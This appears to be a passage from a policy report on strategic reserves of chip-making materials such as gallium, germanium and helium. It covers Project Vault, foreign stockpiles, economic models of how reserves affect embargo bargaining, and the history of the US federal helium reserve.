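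EXIM's first list of interested manufacturers included the battery maker Clarios, GE Vernova, Western Digital and Boeing. None of them runs a logic or memory fab. Western Digital makes hard disk drives, which contain rare earth magnets. Holland & Hart also lists Google, which designs its own AI chips but has them made in Taiwan, so gallium or tungsten stored in the United States would have to be shipped there before it could be used to make them.

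Vault can hold any of the 60 minerals on the US government's 2025 critical minerals list, which includes gallium, germanium, indium, tungsten, antimony, fluorspar and the rare earths but not helium.

### The billion dollars from Glencore and Mercuria

Glencore and Mercuria, two commodity traders based in Switzerland, became VaultCo's founding partners in September 2026. They and the trading firms Traxys and Hartree will find, buy and deliver minerals for the reserve.

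Reports conflict over whose money is involved. *Demand-led Reserves* (Woolcott, 2026) reports that each trader committed $500 million, and *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that the two were committing $1 billion. But *Glencore joins US critical minerals reserve in $500m EXIM deal* (Peyper, 2026) attributes Glencore's half to EXIM, as does Shanghai Metals Market's summary of Glencore's own statement. Both versions could be true if EXIM lends the money and the traders undertake to spend it on minerals. Ámbito's *Minerales críticos* supports that reading, describing $500 million commitments backed by EXIM. The $1 billion is therefore probably part of the existing $10 billion loan and would not make the reserve bigger.

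Lambert said in October that VaultCo would probably announce separate loans to manufacturers, worth several hundred million dollars and perhaps as much as $1 billion. These would go to a first group of more than a dozen companies, with a similar number to follow soon after. The details come from a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026). VaultCo was talking to more than 70 companies at the time. Lambert would not name the borrowers or the quantities, but said manufacturers were asking for particular magnets, powders and alloys, and that he was surprised by how specific their requests were. Such requests support the IEA's argument for storing materials in the form that factories use. They also make the stock harder to share, since one company's alloy may be useless to another.

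### Has Vault bought any chip materials?

The purchases made public are of copper and cobalt. Kostas Bintas, Mercuria's head of metals, said on 15 October that 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper had gone into Vault that week, according to Reuters' *Mercuria livre 12 000 tonnes de cuivre provenant de la RDC*. Shanghai Metals Market described it as a first trial shipment. Earlier in the year, Glencore agreed to buy nearly 2,000 tonnes of cobalt, worth about $115 million. Peyper reported that Glencore expected to sell it on to Vault. Both metals go into chip wiring, though cobalt only in small quantities, and China has not used either to put pressure on chipmakers.

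Gallium and germanium have so far appeared only in plans for the reserve. When Traxys (2026) announced its role in February, it named gallium among the materials the reserve would hold. VaultCo may have bought some since then without disclosing it, because it keeps quantities secret to avoid moving prices.

A year's supply of gallium and germanium would cost under 2% of Vault's budget, so money is not the obstacle. American users consume about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, which would cost $42 million at the price outside China, and about 28 tonnes of germanium, which would cost around $170 million. The Center on Global Energy Policy cites an estimate from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that 60 days of copper, whose supply China does not dominate, would cost $4.9 billion, or 40% of the budget.

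The obstacle is finding the metal. Administration officials have said that Vault will buy worldwide, including from China, and the Center points out that the reserve would then rely on Chinese supplies to absorb a shock from China. That can work while Beijing grants export licences. But buying from China conflicts with Vault's other aim of giving refineries elsewhere a dependable customer, because those refineries charge more and take longer to deliver. The Center suggests that Vault could buy from gallium projects in Louisiana and Australia that already have government funding. The Australian project, at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery, is designed to produce 100 tonnes a year. In August the Pentagon announced a $174 million stake in it, Asia Times reported.

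### Does filling a reserve raise prices?

A reserve has to buy metal before it can release any, and other users need the same metal. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American defence contractors, urged the government to "proceed with caution" on Vault. Its members fear that Vault will compete with them for scarce material and make prices more volatile. EXIM replied that Vault was a "shock absorber for American manufacturers", not a rival for supply.

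EXIM's answer describes a full reserve well, but filling an empty one adds to demand. How much that matters depends on the metal and on whether China will sell. The copper delivered in October was tiny in a market of more than 20 million tonnes a year. Twenty tonnes of gallium is about 2% of world output, and Chinese refiners could supply it from idle plants. If China refused to sell, VaultCo would need 20 tonnes when producers outside China make under nine tonnes of new metal a year, and it would have to outbid other users for that metal, recycled gallium and traders' stocks. The objection is therefore strongest after a cutoff, when companies most want a reserve. The Breakthrough Institute made the same point about the National Defense Stockpile, arguing that adding to its germanium during China's export ban on the United States, which Beijing suspended in November 2025, would have badly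 worsened the shortage for American chipmakers.

Defence contractors have a particular reason to worry about Vault buying rare earths. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon bars Chinese rare earth magnets from military equipment, and the AIA says its members will still need waivers because few companies outside China can make enough of them. Mayer Brown expected Vault to start with rare earths. Vault's civilian members can still use Chinese magnets, but any non-Chinese magnets that VaultCo buys will reduce the only supply contractors can use without a waiver.

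If VaultCo bought only what manufacturers would otherwise have stockpiled themselves, prices would hardly move, but the country would have no more metal than before. Jovanovic told the Council on Foreign Relations that manufacturers hold too little inventory to absorb a shock because their stakeholders do not reward them for it. If he is right, most of what Vault buys will add to the country's stocks, increasing both protection against a shock and pressure on prices. VaultCo's secrecy may stop sellers from raising prices in advance, but its purchases will still add to demand.

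Companies outside the scheme are the most exposed. The Atlantic Council warns that if Vault absorbs much of the non-Chinese supply, it could squeeze American and allied firms looking for the same material. Smaller manufacturers are also less able to pay the upfront fees. Buying slowly, and from new refineries, would reduce the harm, but a reserve filled slowly offers little protection in its first years.

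### Japan and South Korea

Japan has stockpiled rare metals since 1983. The Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC), a state-backed agency, holds the government's share under the law that established it, and companies hold the rest. JOGMEC traditionally holds 42 days of the standard 60-day target, and industry holds 18. In 2020 the economy ministry began setting a separate target for each metal, up to 180 days for those at greatest risk. The 34 eligible minerals include gallium, germanium, indium, tungsten and rare earths. JOGMEC borrows to buy them, with state support for the cost, and sells to Japanese companies when supply fails and the ministry approves. It does not publish how much it holds of each metal, since a supplier could use those figures to work out how long Japan could manage without new supplies.

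JOGMEC's metal stockpile does not include helium. Instead, under a 2022 economic security law, Japan's economy ministry can subsidise companies that secure their own supplies of chip inputs, including helium.

Unlike the American stockpile agencies, JOGMEC also invests in production abroad. Asia Times counts more than 30 resource projects in 15 countries. On 20 August 2026, months after China had restricted sales of gallium and germanium to Japan, the government proposed letting JOGMEC invest without waiting for a Japanese company to join it. A stake in a refinery can keep supplying metal after a stockpile runs out, but it takes years to produce any.

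Two bodies hold South Korea's reserves. The Public Procurement Service, the government's central purchasing office, stocks industrial metals such as aluminium, copper and tin under procurement law. The Korea Mine Rehabilitation and Mineral Resources Corporation (KOMIR) stocks rarer metals, and a resource security law that took effect in February 2025 gave its stockpile a firmer legal basis. Public money finances both. In a 2023 strategy, the government set a target of 100 days' worth of critical minerals, up from an average of 54, and promised delivery to companies within eight days of an emergency release.

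The Procurement Service sells to Korean manufacturers in ordinary times as well as in emergencies, often at a small discount, and publishes its prices, so it works partly as a wholesaler for small firms. KOMIR holds its metals mainly for emergencies and discloses little about individual stocks. When China announced its gallium controls in July 2023, the industry ministry said the state held enough gallium for about 40 days of use.

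### What can outsiders know about China's stocks?

China's National Food and Strategic Reserves Administration manages the state's metal stockpiles, and state-owned producers hold stocks too. A revised Mineral Resources Law, in force since July 2025, provides for three kinds of strategic reserve: stored products, spare production capacity and deposits left unmined. For gallium, the spare capacity of about 700 tonnes a year may matter more than any stored metal. The government publishes no targets, tonnages or general release rules for the metals.

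Outside analysts estimate what is missing from the published trade and production figures:

ΔS = P + M − X − C

where ΔS is the change in all stocks over a year, P is production, M imports, X exports and C consumption. They then subtract any change in the stocks they can see, such as metal in exchange warehouses, and treat the remainder as hidden stockpiling by the state or by companies.

The formula's weak point is consumption, which nobody measures directly. Suppose China produced 900 tonnes of gallium in a year, imported none, exported 100 and used an estimated 750. The formula would show 50 tonnes going into storage. If true consumption were 10% higher, at 825 tonnes, stocks would have fallen by 25 tonnes. Errors of this size are ordinary, and they add up when analysts combine several years of estimates. The formula also doesn't show who owns the metal.

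Analysts therefore look for other evidence, including tenders, smelters' announcements and trade-press reports of state purchases. The Chinese government occasionally reveals some of what it holds. In July 2021, with metal prices high, it auctioned 20,000 tonnes of copper, 50,000 of aluminium and 30,000 of zinc, the first of several public sales. It has been less open about minor metals. The Fanya Metal Exchange in Kunming, a private investment scheme that collapsed in 2015, had accumulated about 3,600 tonnes of indium, more than four years of world output at the time. Apparent demand for a minor metal can turn out to be stockpiling, and outsiders can mistake a large private hoard for a state reserve.

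DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported in June that China was starting to build its own helium stock, while the loss of Qatari gas was straining supply and the Japanese gas company Nippon Sanso was about to raise its prices by more than 30% on average. By late August, according to Li's *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (2026), China was speeding up its efforts to secure helium but still relied heavily on imports. Storing liquid helium in tanks would give China only weeks of cover, but it already stores natural gas in salt caverns in Jiangsu province, so it may have the geology to keep helium for years.

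### The European Union and Taiwan

The EU has rules on stockpiles but does not yet have a joint stockpile of chip metals. Under the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, member states report any strategic stocks to the European Commission, which can compare them with a benchmark for a safe level, but they do not have to hold any. The Act classes gallium, germanium, tungsten and magnet rare earths as strategic, and helium only as critical, a lower category. In December 2025 the Commission published a plan called RESourceEU, which promised about €3 billion for raw material projects and a pilot for joint stockpiling in 2026. The members still have to agree who pays, where to store the metal and which country's factories get it first in a shortage. Agreeing whose factories come first will be hardest, because Germany has much more chip manufacturing than most of the countries that would share the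 cost.

Taiwan requires stocks of oil and natural gas, and its defence mobilisation law requires ministries to plan reserves of essential goods. Taiwan's fabs depend on chipmakers and their suppliers to hold inventories of helium, neon, gallium and photoresist. These inventories may be large, but the government doesn't own them, and companies can run them down without permission.

In the table, "disclosed" means that the holder or its government has published the information, "estimated" means that outsiders have inferred it, and "secret" means that the holder withholds it.

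| System | Manager and legal basis | Target | Who may draw, and when | Chip materials held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Defense Stockpile | Defense Logistics Agency, under the Stock Piling Act (disclosed) | Shortfall in a modelled four-year emergency (method disclosed) | Defence users, by order of the president or designated officials (disclosed) | 14 tonnes of germanium (disclosed); antimony on order (disclosed) |
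| Project Vault | VaultCo, under an EXIM loan (disclosed) | Set by manufacturers' commitments (secret) | Participating companies, in pre-defined disruptions (triggers secret) | 12,000 tonnes of copper (disclosed); other quantities secret |
| Japan | JOGMEC and companies, under JOGMEC's law (disclosed) | 60 days as standard, up to 180 for some metals (disclosed) | Japanese companies, with ministry approval (disclosed) | Gallium, germanium and others eligible (disclosed); tonnages secret |
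| South Korea | Public Procurement Service and KOMIR, under procurement and resource security laws (disclosed) | 100 days for critical minerals (disclosed) | Korean companies; routine sales of industrial metals, emergency release of rarer ones (disclosed) | About 40 days of gallium in 2023 (disclosed); most others secret |
| China, metals | National Food and Strategic Reserves Administration, under the Mineral Resources Law (disclosed) | Secret | Some public auctions of industrial metals (disclosed); otherwise secret | Estimated only |
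| China, helium | Reserve reported as planned | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| European Union | Commission and member states, under the Critical Raw Materials Act (disclosed) | No binding target (disclosed) | No joint rule yet | No joint stock; national stocks partly disclosed |
| Taiwan | No known state reserve | None known | Companies use their own inventory | Company inventory, mostly secret |

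## How could a reserve change bargaining between states?

Japan and South Korea set their stockpile targets to keep factories running, but the targets would also matter to a foreign government deciding whether to stop selling to them. The longer the factories can run on stockpiled material, the longer an embargo has to last before it hurts. Political scientists have explained how dependence on trade gives one state power over another, and economists have worked out how a stockpile changes that power.

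### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade strengthens a state. The state can import what its industry and army need, which he called the supply effect. It can also threaten its partners with the loss of trade, which he called the influence effect. In the 1930s Germany bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria, Hungary and Yugoslavia, while those countries accounted for a small share of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt them far more. Hirschman listed large stocks of strategic materials among the ways a state could keep the supply effect in wartime. A stock also weakens the influence effect on its holder, who has less to fear from a temporary loss of trade.

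Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive to a cutoff if it suffers before it can respond, and vulnerable if it still suffers after trying other suppliers and substitutes. A stock of gallium makes a radar maker less sensitive, but it reduces vulnerability only if somebody uses the time to restart a refinery.

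In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that this older account missed the power that comes from networks. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to route their dealings through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or read what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure.

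American chip controls, which reach chips made in Taiwan with American tools, fit this theory well. China's hold on gallium is closer to the simpler case of one seller and no substitute. The difference matters for stockpiling because a country can store gallium but not access to a payment system. The panopticon effect still seems to apply to minerals. Export licence applications usually name the user and the purpose, so officials who read enough of them can estimate how long each buyer would last without new supplies.

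### How a stock delays the harm

Suppose a country loses $10 million for each month it goes without an imported material. The supplier's government embargoes the material and demands a concession that would cost the country $30 million. Without a stockpile, the country does better to concede if it expects the embargo to last more than three months. With a four-month stockpile, its losses begin only in the fifth month, so the threshold rises to seven months.

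In general, let *h* be the monthly harm, *c* the cost of the concession, T the cover and E the expected length of the embargo. Holding out to the end costs less than giving in if

E < T + *c* / *h*

The formula assumes the length of the embargo is known, but uncertainty about it makes a stock less valuable. If the embargo has the same chance of ending in every month, the expected number of months the stock fails to cover is E × e^(−T/E). An embargo with an expected length of seven months then costs the country about 40, because some embargoes run far longer and the short ones don't offset them. The threshold falls from seven months to just under six.

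The country has a third choice, which is to refuse at first, use up the stock and then decide again. Even a country that expects a year-long embargo has no reason to give in on the first day, since it can make the same concession four months later and the embargo may end before then. The drawbacks are that it will have to refill the stock, probably at a higher price, and that the supplier may ask for more once the stock is gone.

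A stockpile gives a country less bargaining power as the country draws it down. Past losses can't be recovered, so at each date the country compares what it would give up by conceding with the losses still to come if it holds out.

| Months since supply stopped | Cover left | Gives in if it expects the embargo to last more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 7 more months |
| 2 | 2 months | 5 more months |
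| 4 | None | 3 more months |

When the reserve runs out after four months, the country is in the same position as if it had never had one. A supplier that knows this will try to convince the country on that day that the embargo will continue.

### Smaller demands

The supplier's government can also respond to a stockpile by demanding less. Both sides might expect an embargo to last five months, with the importing country losing 10 units of value for each month without materials. That country would concede up to 50 units to avoid the embargo if it had no stockpile, but only up to 10 if it had four months of cover.

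In *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources* (1984), Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi modeled oil negotiations in which a country's ability to withstand an embargo influences the price it negotiates. They assumed that nobody can enforce a long-term delivery contract across national borders, so the buyer can't lock in a good price while its reserve is full and then run the reserve down. It needs the reserve again at the next negotiation, which makes the stored oil valuable even in years when nobody threatens an embargo.

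Clifford and Crawford (1987), in *Short-Term Contracting and Strategic Oil Reserves*, found that relying on short-term contracts gives countries fewer ways to smooth their consumption over time and makes them less tolerant of swings in it. An export licence offers even less assurance, because the ministry that granted it can refuse the next one.

### How fast to use it up

The example assumes that factories run normally until the last kilogram and then stop, but a careful government would not use its stock that way. *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) and *Optimal stockpiling policies for resource-dependent economies* (Behrens, 1990) study how a country under threat of an embargo should manage its stock. During an embargo, the holder must choose between using a unit now and keeping it. A unit kept until next month will be worth more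 if the embargo continues, but will fall back to its normal value if the embargo ends.

Let *v* be what the unit is worth to its best user today, *v′* what it will be worth next month if the embargo continues, *n* its normal value and *q* the chance that the embargo ends within the month. Ignoring interest, the holder should be indifferent between using the unit now and keeping it when

*v* = (1 − *q*) × *v′* + *q* × *n*

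If the normal value is 100, today's value is 150 and the disruption has a 20% chance of ending each month, *v′* must be 162.5. A month later the same rule gives about 178. A well-managed stock therefore releases less each month, and the least valuable uses stop first. Rationing causes some harm from the first day but delays the worst of it compared with the simple example.

Behrens studied countries that produce some of the material themselves and use it to make other goods. He found that the best policy depends heavily on whether the country can borrow freely and on how it uses its labour and capital during the embargo. Redeploying them is hard for a chip-producing country, since a fab can't switch to making something else while its gas supply is cut off.

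### When the supplier would not start

An embargo also costs the state that imposes it, so a large enough reserve can deter one. Suppose the concession is worth 20 to the supplier's government and lost sales cost it 4 a month, so it would accept up to five months of losses to win it. A buyer with no stock can hold out for only three months, so it gives in as soon as it believes the threat. A buyer with four months of stock gives in when the stock runs out, because it could then last only three more months, while the supplier would still accept another five. The embargo costs the supplier 16 and wins it 20, so the supplier goes ahead. If the buyer had six months of stock, the embargo would cost 24, and a government that knew this would not start one.

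| Supplier's monthly loss | Months it would continue for a prize of 20 | Cover that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | None needed, since the buyer can hold out for 3 months without a stock |
| 4 | 5 | More than 5 months |
| 2 | 10 | More than 10 months |
| 1 | 20 | More than 20 months |

The supplier's losses therefore matter as much as the buyer's stock, and for gallium those losses are tiny. World output was worth about $520 million in 2025, so China's producers would lose less than $45 million a month if China stopped selling gallium to everyone. A concession worth $5 billion would cover those losses for more than nine years, and no government is planning a stock that would last that long.

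An embargo can hurt the country that imposes it in other ways, which probably matter more. The target may retaliate, and customers may find other suppliers and not come back. The economist Alasdair Smith, writing about trade between the West and the Soviet bloc, argued that the United States might have reached "the worst of all possible worlds" by acquiring a reputation for ineffective embargoes. He argued that multinational companies decide where to invest partly by guessing which embargoes will come, so those guesses affect how much an embargo threat can hurt them. A failed embargo on gallium could give China the same reputation. Foreign buyers would have learned how to manage, and China's next threat would be less effective.

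The buyer may expect to lose more by conceding than the terms of the demand suggest. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that states which expect to clash again worry that giving in now will weaken them next time. Rivals therefore threaten each other readily and concede little, while allies seldom threaten each other and concede more. In the example, a rival might put its loss from conceding at 60 instead of 30, and would then hold out for six months with no stock and ten months with a four-month stock. The stock also adds four months for an ally, but this is a much larger proportional increase because the ally would otherwise concede sooner.

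### Deterrence by flooding the market

*The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence* (Ahn 2007) calculates how large an American oil reserve would have to be to stop OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, from cutting output to raise prices. In the model, a reserve can deter a cut as well as help the buyer wait it out. If OPEC cuts output, the United States releases oil, which pushes the world price back down and reduces what OPEC earns from the cut. OPEC refrains as long as it expects to lose more from the release than it gains from the cut.

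A reserve can deliver this punishment only a limited number of times. OPEC can track how many barrels are left, and once they are gone it can restrict output indefinitely without being punished. Ahn therefore looked for a reserve large enough that OPEC would rather accept the punishment and return to normal output than keep restricting output until the reserve was empty. His main calculation gave 505 days of total American consumption, while the actual reserve covered about 30 days.

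| Assumption changed | Minimum reserve, in days of US consumption |
|---|---|
| None: a united OPEC with 41% of world supply | 505 |
| Only half of OPEC's supply is behind the cut | 394 |
| The rich countries of the OECD pool their reserves | 409 |
| An embargo costs OPEC seven times as much internally and diplomatically | 338 |
| Oil is 10% of OPEC's income instead of 43% | 365 |
| Other producers and buyers respond less to price | 688 |

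Ahn settled on about 400 days as a conservative target. That is much more than any cover target for chip metals, but his number doesn't apply to them. He assumed that OPEC wants revenue and can't single out one country, because oil sells on a world market. A ministry that withholds gallium to win a concession isn't seeking a higher price or more sales, so releasing gallium from an American stockpile would hardly punish it. It can also refuse licences to one country while granting them to others. A stockpile of chip metals can therefore deter an embargo only by making it take too long to work.

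Several importers could strengthen their position by agreeing to share their stocks, because a supplier would then have to outlast all of them to win a concession from one. The IEA makes a related claim that stockpiles in general, even unused, show the market that an export restriction need not cripple industry immediately.

Company inventory also adds to a country's cover, and a foreign ministry will count it if it can. *U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy* (Dresch, 1984) argued that the American government should leave stockpiling to the private sector. The case against relying on companies is strongest where a stock influences the supplier. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1977) pointed out that if a larger stock makes an embargo less likely, everyone in the country benefits, including firms that stored nothing. No firm has reason to pay for the others' benefit,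 so companies acting alone will store too little. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the same reasoning to decide which goods deserve a government's attention. It argues that importance isn't enough, because firms and armies look after many important goods well without help.

### Time to replace the supplier

Ding and Dafoe give nitrates in the First World War as an example of a good that is essential, hard to replace and supplied mainly by one country. Germany made its explosives with nitrates from Chile, and the British naval blockade stopped the shipments. German factories used up existing stocks, including nitrate that the army had seized at Antwerp, until chemical plants could make nitrates from synthetic ammonia on a large scale. Germany already had the process and its first ammonia plant when the war began, so a modest stock was enough.

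Four months of gallium would run out 20 months before a refinery that takes two years to build was ready. In the example, the country would lose 200 over those 20 months, far more than the 30 it would cost to concede. Once supply has stopped, a stock gives a country enough time only if the replacement is already well advanced or the stock is very large.

Several economists have treated stockpiles as one part of a wider policy. Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, studied industries in which producers' costs fall with practice. A country that fears an embargo on such a good can lower its later costs by making some of it at home early, even while imports are cheaper. McGuire, in *Uncertainty, Risk Aversion, and Optimal Defense Against Interruptions in Supply*, compared reserves with standby plants and support for domestic production, and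 showed that the best mix depends on how strongly a country dislikes risk.

### How a reserve can fail or backfire

**A supplier may impose an embargo before the reserve is large enough to deter it.** In the example, a supplier that loses 4 a month can gain from an embargo until the buyer has more than five months of cover. If the buyer starts from nothing and adds one month of cover every quarter, the supplier has 15 months to act, and it loses least by acting early. Ahn warned of the same danger with oil, that OPEC might start a price war before the reserve was full. He suggested that the United States could set aside oil still in the ground instead of buying it, provided that it built the wells and pipelines to release the oil quickly. Gallium importers don't have this option, because they would need working refineries, and with those they would hardly need a stockpile.

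Nichols and Zeckhauser give some reason to think that a commercial seller would not cut off a buyer for building a stockpile. They modelled a monopolist who sets a price in each of two periods and a government that can buy extra in the first and release it in the second. Suppose a market would use 100 units at a price of zero and one unit less for each increase of 1 in the price, with no production, storage or interest costs. Without a stockpile, the monopolist charges 50 in both periods. If the government can stockpile, their equations give a price of about 53 and then 35, with 29 units stored. The buyers are about 7% better off, and the seller earns about 6% more because it sells more in the first period.

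Nichols and Zeckhauser assume that the seller wants money and has no political aims, so their result applies better to a refinery than to the ministry that licenses its exports. Importers can reduce the risk by buying before relations get worse, but they often wait too long. According to Eaton and Eckstein (1984), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, the United States postponed purchases for its oil reserve in late 1978 because the market was tightening.

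Secrecy about a reserve's size weakens deterrence. Suppose the buyer has enough stock for seven months but the supplier believes it has enough for two. The supplier expects an embargo to cost it 8 and win a concession worth 20, so it starts one that it would have avoided had it known the truth, and both sides lose. But a supplier that knows the stock will last only two months also knows how long to wait. A government with a large stock should therefore announce it and one with a small stock should keep quiet, but a clever supplier will then infer from silence that the stock is small.

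Japan's compromise of publishing its target but keeping the tonnages secret seems reasonable. The rules for release also matter, because a stockpile won't deter anyone if officials hesitate to use it. Ahn made credible release a condition of his whole scheme, and the IEA wants clear and transparent rules, though mainly to keep stockpiles from distorting markets. As long as Project Vault's triggers are secret, a Chinese official can't tell whether delaying an export licence would lead to a release.

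**A full reserve may make a country less willing to diversify.** Bahel (2011), in *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, found that an oil importer's incentive to develop a substitute grows as its reserves run down, and so is weakest when they are full. In Bahel's model this is sensible planning, because a country with ample reserves can take longer over research. It becomes a problem when a government fills its reserve and then cuts the budget for new refineries as if the supply problem were solved.

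In *Beyond asymmetry*, written in the 1970s, Hirschman criticised his own earlier work for neglecting how countries escape unequal dependence. He argued that the weaker country may work harder to escape because it thinks about the relationship constantly, while the stronger one is occupied with other matters. An ample reserve could remove some of that motive. Buying the stock from new refineries is probably the best remedy, because the purchases would also help replace the existing supplier.

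A state with a reserve may be more willing to escalate. Suppose a government values a new export control at 25 and expects the other side to answer with a five-month embargo. Without a stockpile, it would lose 50 from the embargo, so it holds back. Four months of cover would reduce the loss to 10, making the control worthwhile. A reserve can therefore help a country make demands as well as refuse them. Farrell and Newman report Nye's argument that states with entangled economies attack each other less because they would hurt themselves. A stockpile weakens that restraint. A rival may conclude that a reserve is preparation for a trade war and build its own.

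Supporters of stockpiles can answer that there is nothing wrong with a reserve making a government more willing to impose a new control, if the control was a good idea and only blackmail had prevented it. They can also say that four months of cover protects against a five-month embargo but not against a two-year one, or against an embargo on a different material. Both replies are fair, but they do little to address the risk that a government will overestimate its cover. Officials could easily do so, because they can see a full warehouse but not the inventories of a thousand small suppliers.

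### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What should happen if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The holder's factories keep running, and it refuses the demand or settles for less until its stock runs low | Countries with and without stocks give in at the same time and on the same terms |
| Deterrence | The supplier spares countries with large, known stocks and cuts off others | The supplier cuts off a country whose stock it knows to be large |
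| Time for new supply | New refineries or substitutes start work before the stock runs out | The stock runs out while the replacements are still on paper |
| Pre-emption | The supplier tightens controls soon after a buyer announces a reserve | The supplier keeps selling to the reserve |
| Escalation | The holder tightens its own controls after filling its stock | It tightens them just as readily with an empty stock |

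Deterrence is the hardest of these to check. Game theorists who study sanctions point out that if both sides can foresee the result of an embargo, either the target gives in before it starts or the other side never threatens it. The embargoes that happen are therefore mostly ones that somebody misjudged, and studying only those makes economic threats seem less effective than they are. It also makes reserves seem less effective, because lists of cases leave out the embargoes that a reserve prevented.

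Stocks can get too much credit for a country's ability to withstand an export cutoff. Tippee (2006), in *Strategic Stocks Weaken Threat of Oil Export Cuts*, argued that cutting oil exports had lost its leverage since the Arab embargo of 1973–74, citing the 4.1 billion barrels IEA members held in emergency stocks. But the Strauss Center's *Oil as a Weapon* describes how the United States and Britain got through the Arab embargo of 1967, before the IEA existed, by importing from other countries. Judging whether a stock made the difference requires knowing how much of the missing material came from storage and how much from other sellers. Other sellers can't have supplied much gallium, so a buyer that kept operating probably relied on stocks, recycled metal or Chinese metal that reached it through a third country.

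When a war or an accident stops supply, nobody is asking for a concession and there is nobody to deter. The loss of Qatari helium in 2026 can therefore show only whether stocks delayed the harm and lasted until helium arrived from elsewhere.

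## Why did the United States sell its helium reserve?

The US government had no helium stockpile to draw on when Qatar's supply stopped in 2026. It had owned one for about six decades in the Bush Dome, a rock formation near Amarillo, Texas, but sold it to Messer in 2024. Cold War planners had filled the dome for a surge in demand that never came, and by the mid-1990s the program's debt was so large that both parties wanted to get rid of the reserve. Congress ordered the sale for these reasons, which had little to do with chips.

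### Filling the dome

The Helium Act of 1925 made the Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, responsible for supplying helium to federal users. The military wanted it for airships because it does not burn. The Bureau was the only helium producer from 1937 to 1960, according to *Helium Program* (Garcia-Diaz, 2013), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

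In 1960 Congress added a stockpile, mainly for defence and the space programme. The Bureau signed long-term contracts with natural gas companies in Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, which built plants to separate the helium that would otherwise have escaped when customers burned the gas. A pipeline carried it to the dome as crude helium, a mixture that must be purified before use. The government planned to buy helium in the 1960s, sell it in the 1970s and recover its costs by 1980 (Massol and Rifaat, 2018, *Phasing out the U.S. Federal Helium Reserve*).

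By 1973 the dome held more than 35 billion cubic feet of helium (about a billion cubic metres), enough to last more than 50 years at the then-current consumption of some 650 million cubic feet a year. The government cancelled its contracts to buy helium. The gas companies had no other buyer for most of it, so they shut the separation plants and let 2.2 billion cubic feet a year escape, over three times what users consumed.

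The 1960 law required the Bureau to charge enough to cover all its costs, including interest on the money it had borrowed. Private helium was cheaper, so almost nobody outside the government bought from the Bureau, and interest built up faster than sales could cover it. A debt of about $290 million had grown to $1.3 billion by September 1991. The GAO calculated that repaying it by the legal deadline of 1995 would require charging federal agencies over $3,000 per thousand cubic feet (28 cubic metres), when the price was $55. It advised Congress to cancel the debt, since the government owed the interest only to itself. Cancelling it was sound accounting, but the interest still reflected a real cost, because the government could have used the money for something else during those 30 years.

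### The 1996 price formula

President Clinton made privatising the helium programme a goal in 1995. The next year Scott Klug, a Republican congressman, called the reserve "a laughingstock" and said that "blimps have absolutely nothing to do with national security", according to Marketplace's *The federal government wants to sell off its helium reserve*. The Helium Privatization Act of 1996 froze the debt and ordered the Interior Department to offer all but 600 million cubic feet for sale by 2015, in equal yearly amounts. It set a minimum price:

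P = (D / V) × I

where D is the frozen debt, V the volume for sale and I an adjustment for inflation. D was $1.37 billion. The dome held about 30.5 billion cubic feet in 1996, according to the Interior Department's *Federal Helium Program* (2013), which left about 29.9 billion to sell. Dividing gives roughly $46 per thousand cubic feet, and inflation had raised the price to $49.50 by 2000. The Bureau of Land Management, which took over the reserve when the Bureau of Mines closed, charged the minimum.

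When the Act passed, the federal price was almost double what private companies paid for crude helium, and a committee of experts predicted in 2000 that refiners would buy very little from the reserve. But demand from Asian chip and optical fibre factories grew quickly, and private sellers used the federal price as a benchmark when they renegotiated old contracts. By about 2007 private and federal crude cost roughly the same, according to the National Research Council's *Selling the Nation's Helium Reserve* (2010). The price of refined helium kept rising, while the formula kept the price of federal crude from rising much faster than inflation.

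| Fiscal year | Federal crude price, $ per thousand cubic feet | Refined price, estimated | Share of the federal helium on offer that refiners bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 49.50 | 42–50 | Large-scale sales not yet begun |
| 2004 | 54.00 | 60–65 | 32% |
| 2006 | 56.50 | 80–85 | 75% |
| 2008 | 60.50 | 115–135 | 78% |
| 2010 | 64.75 | 140–160 | 100% |
| 2012 | 75.75 | 160–180 | 100% |

Refined helium cost about the same as federal crude in 2000 and more than twice as much in 2012. Refining costs are unlikely to have risen that much, so the four companies with refineries on the federal pipeline probably kept much of the difference. Interior's auditors concluded that the Bureau was not charging market value. Elmore (2013) told Congress in *The Past, Present and Future of the Federal Helium Program* that each 1% increase in the price of the remaining stock would bring in another $10 million.

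### Did cheap federal helium cause the shortages?

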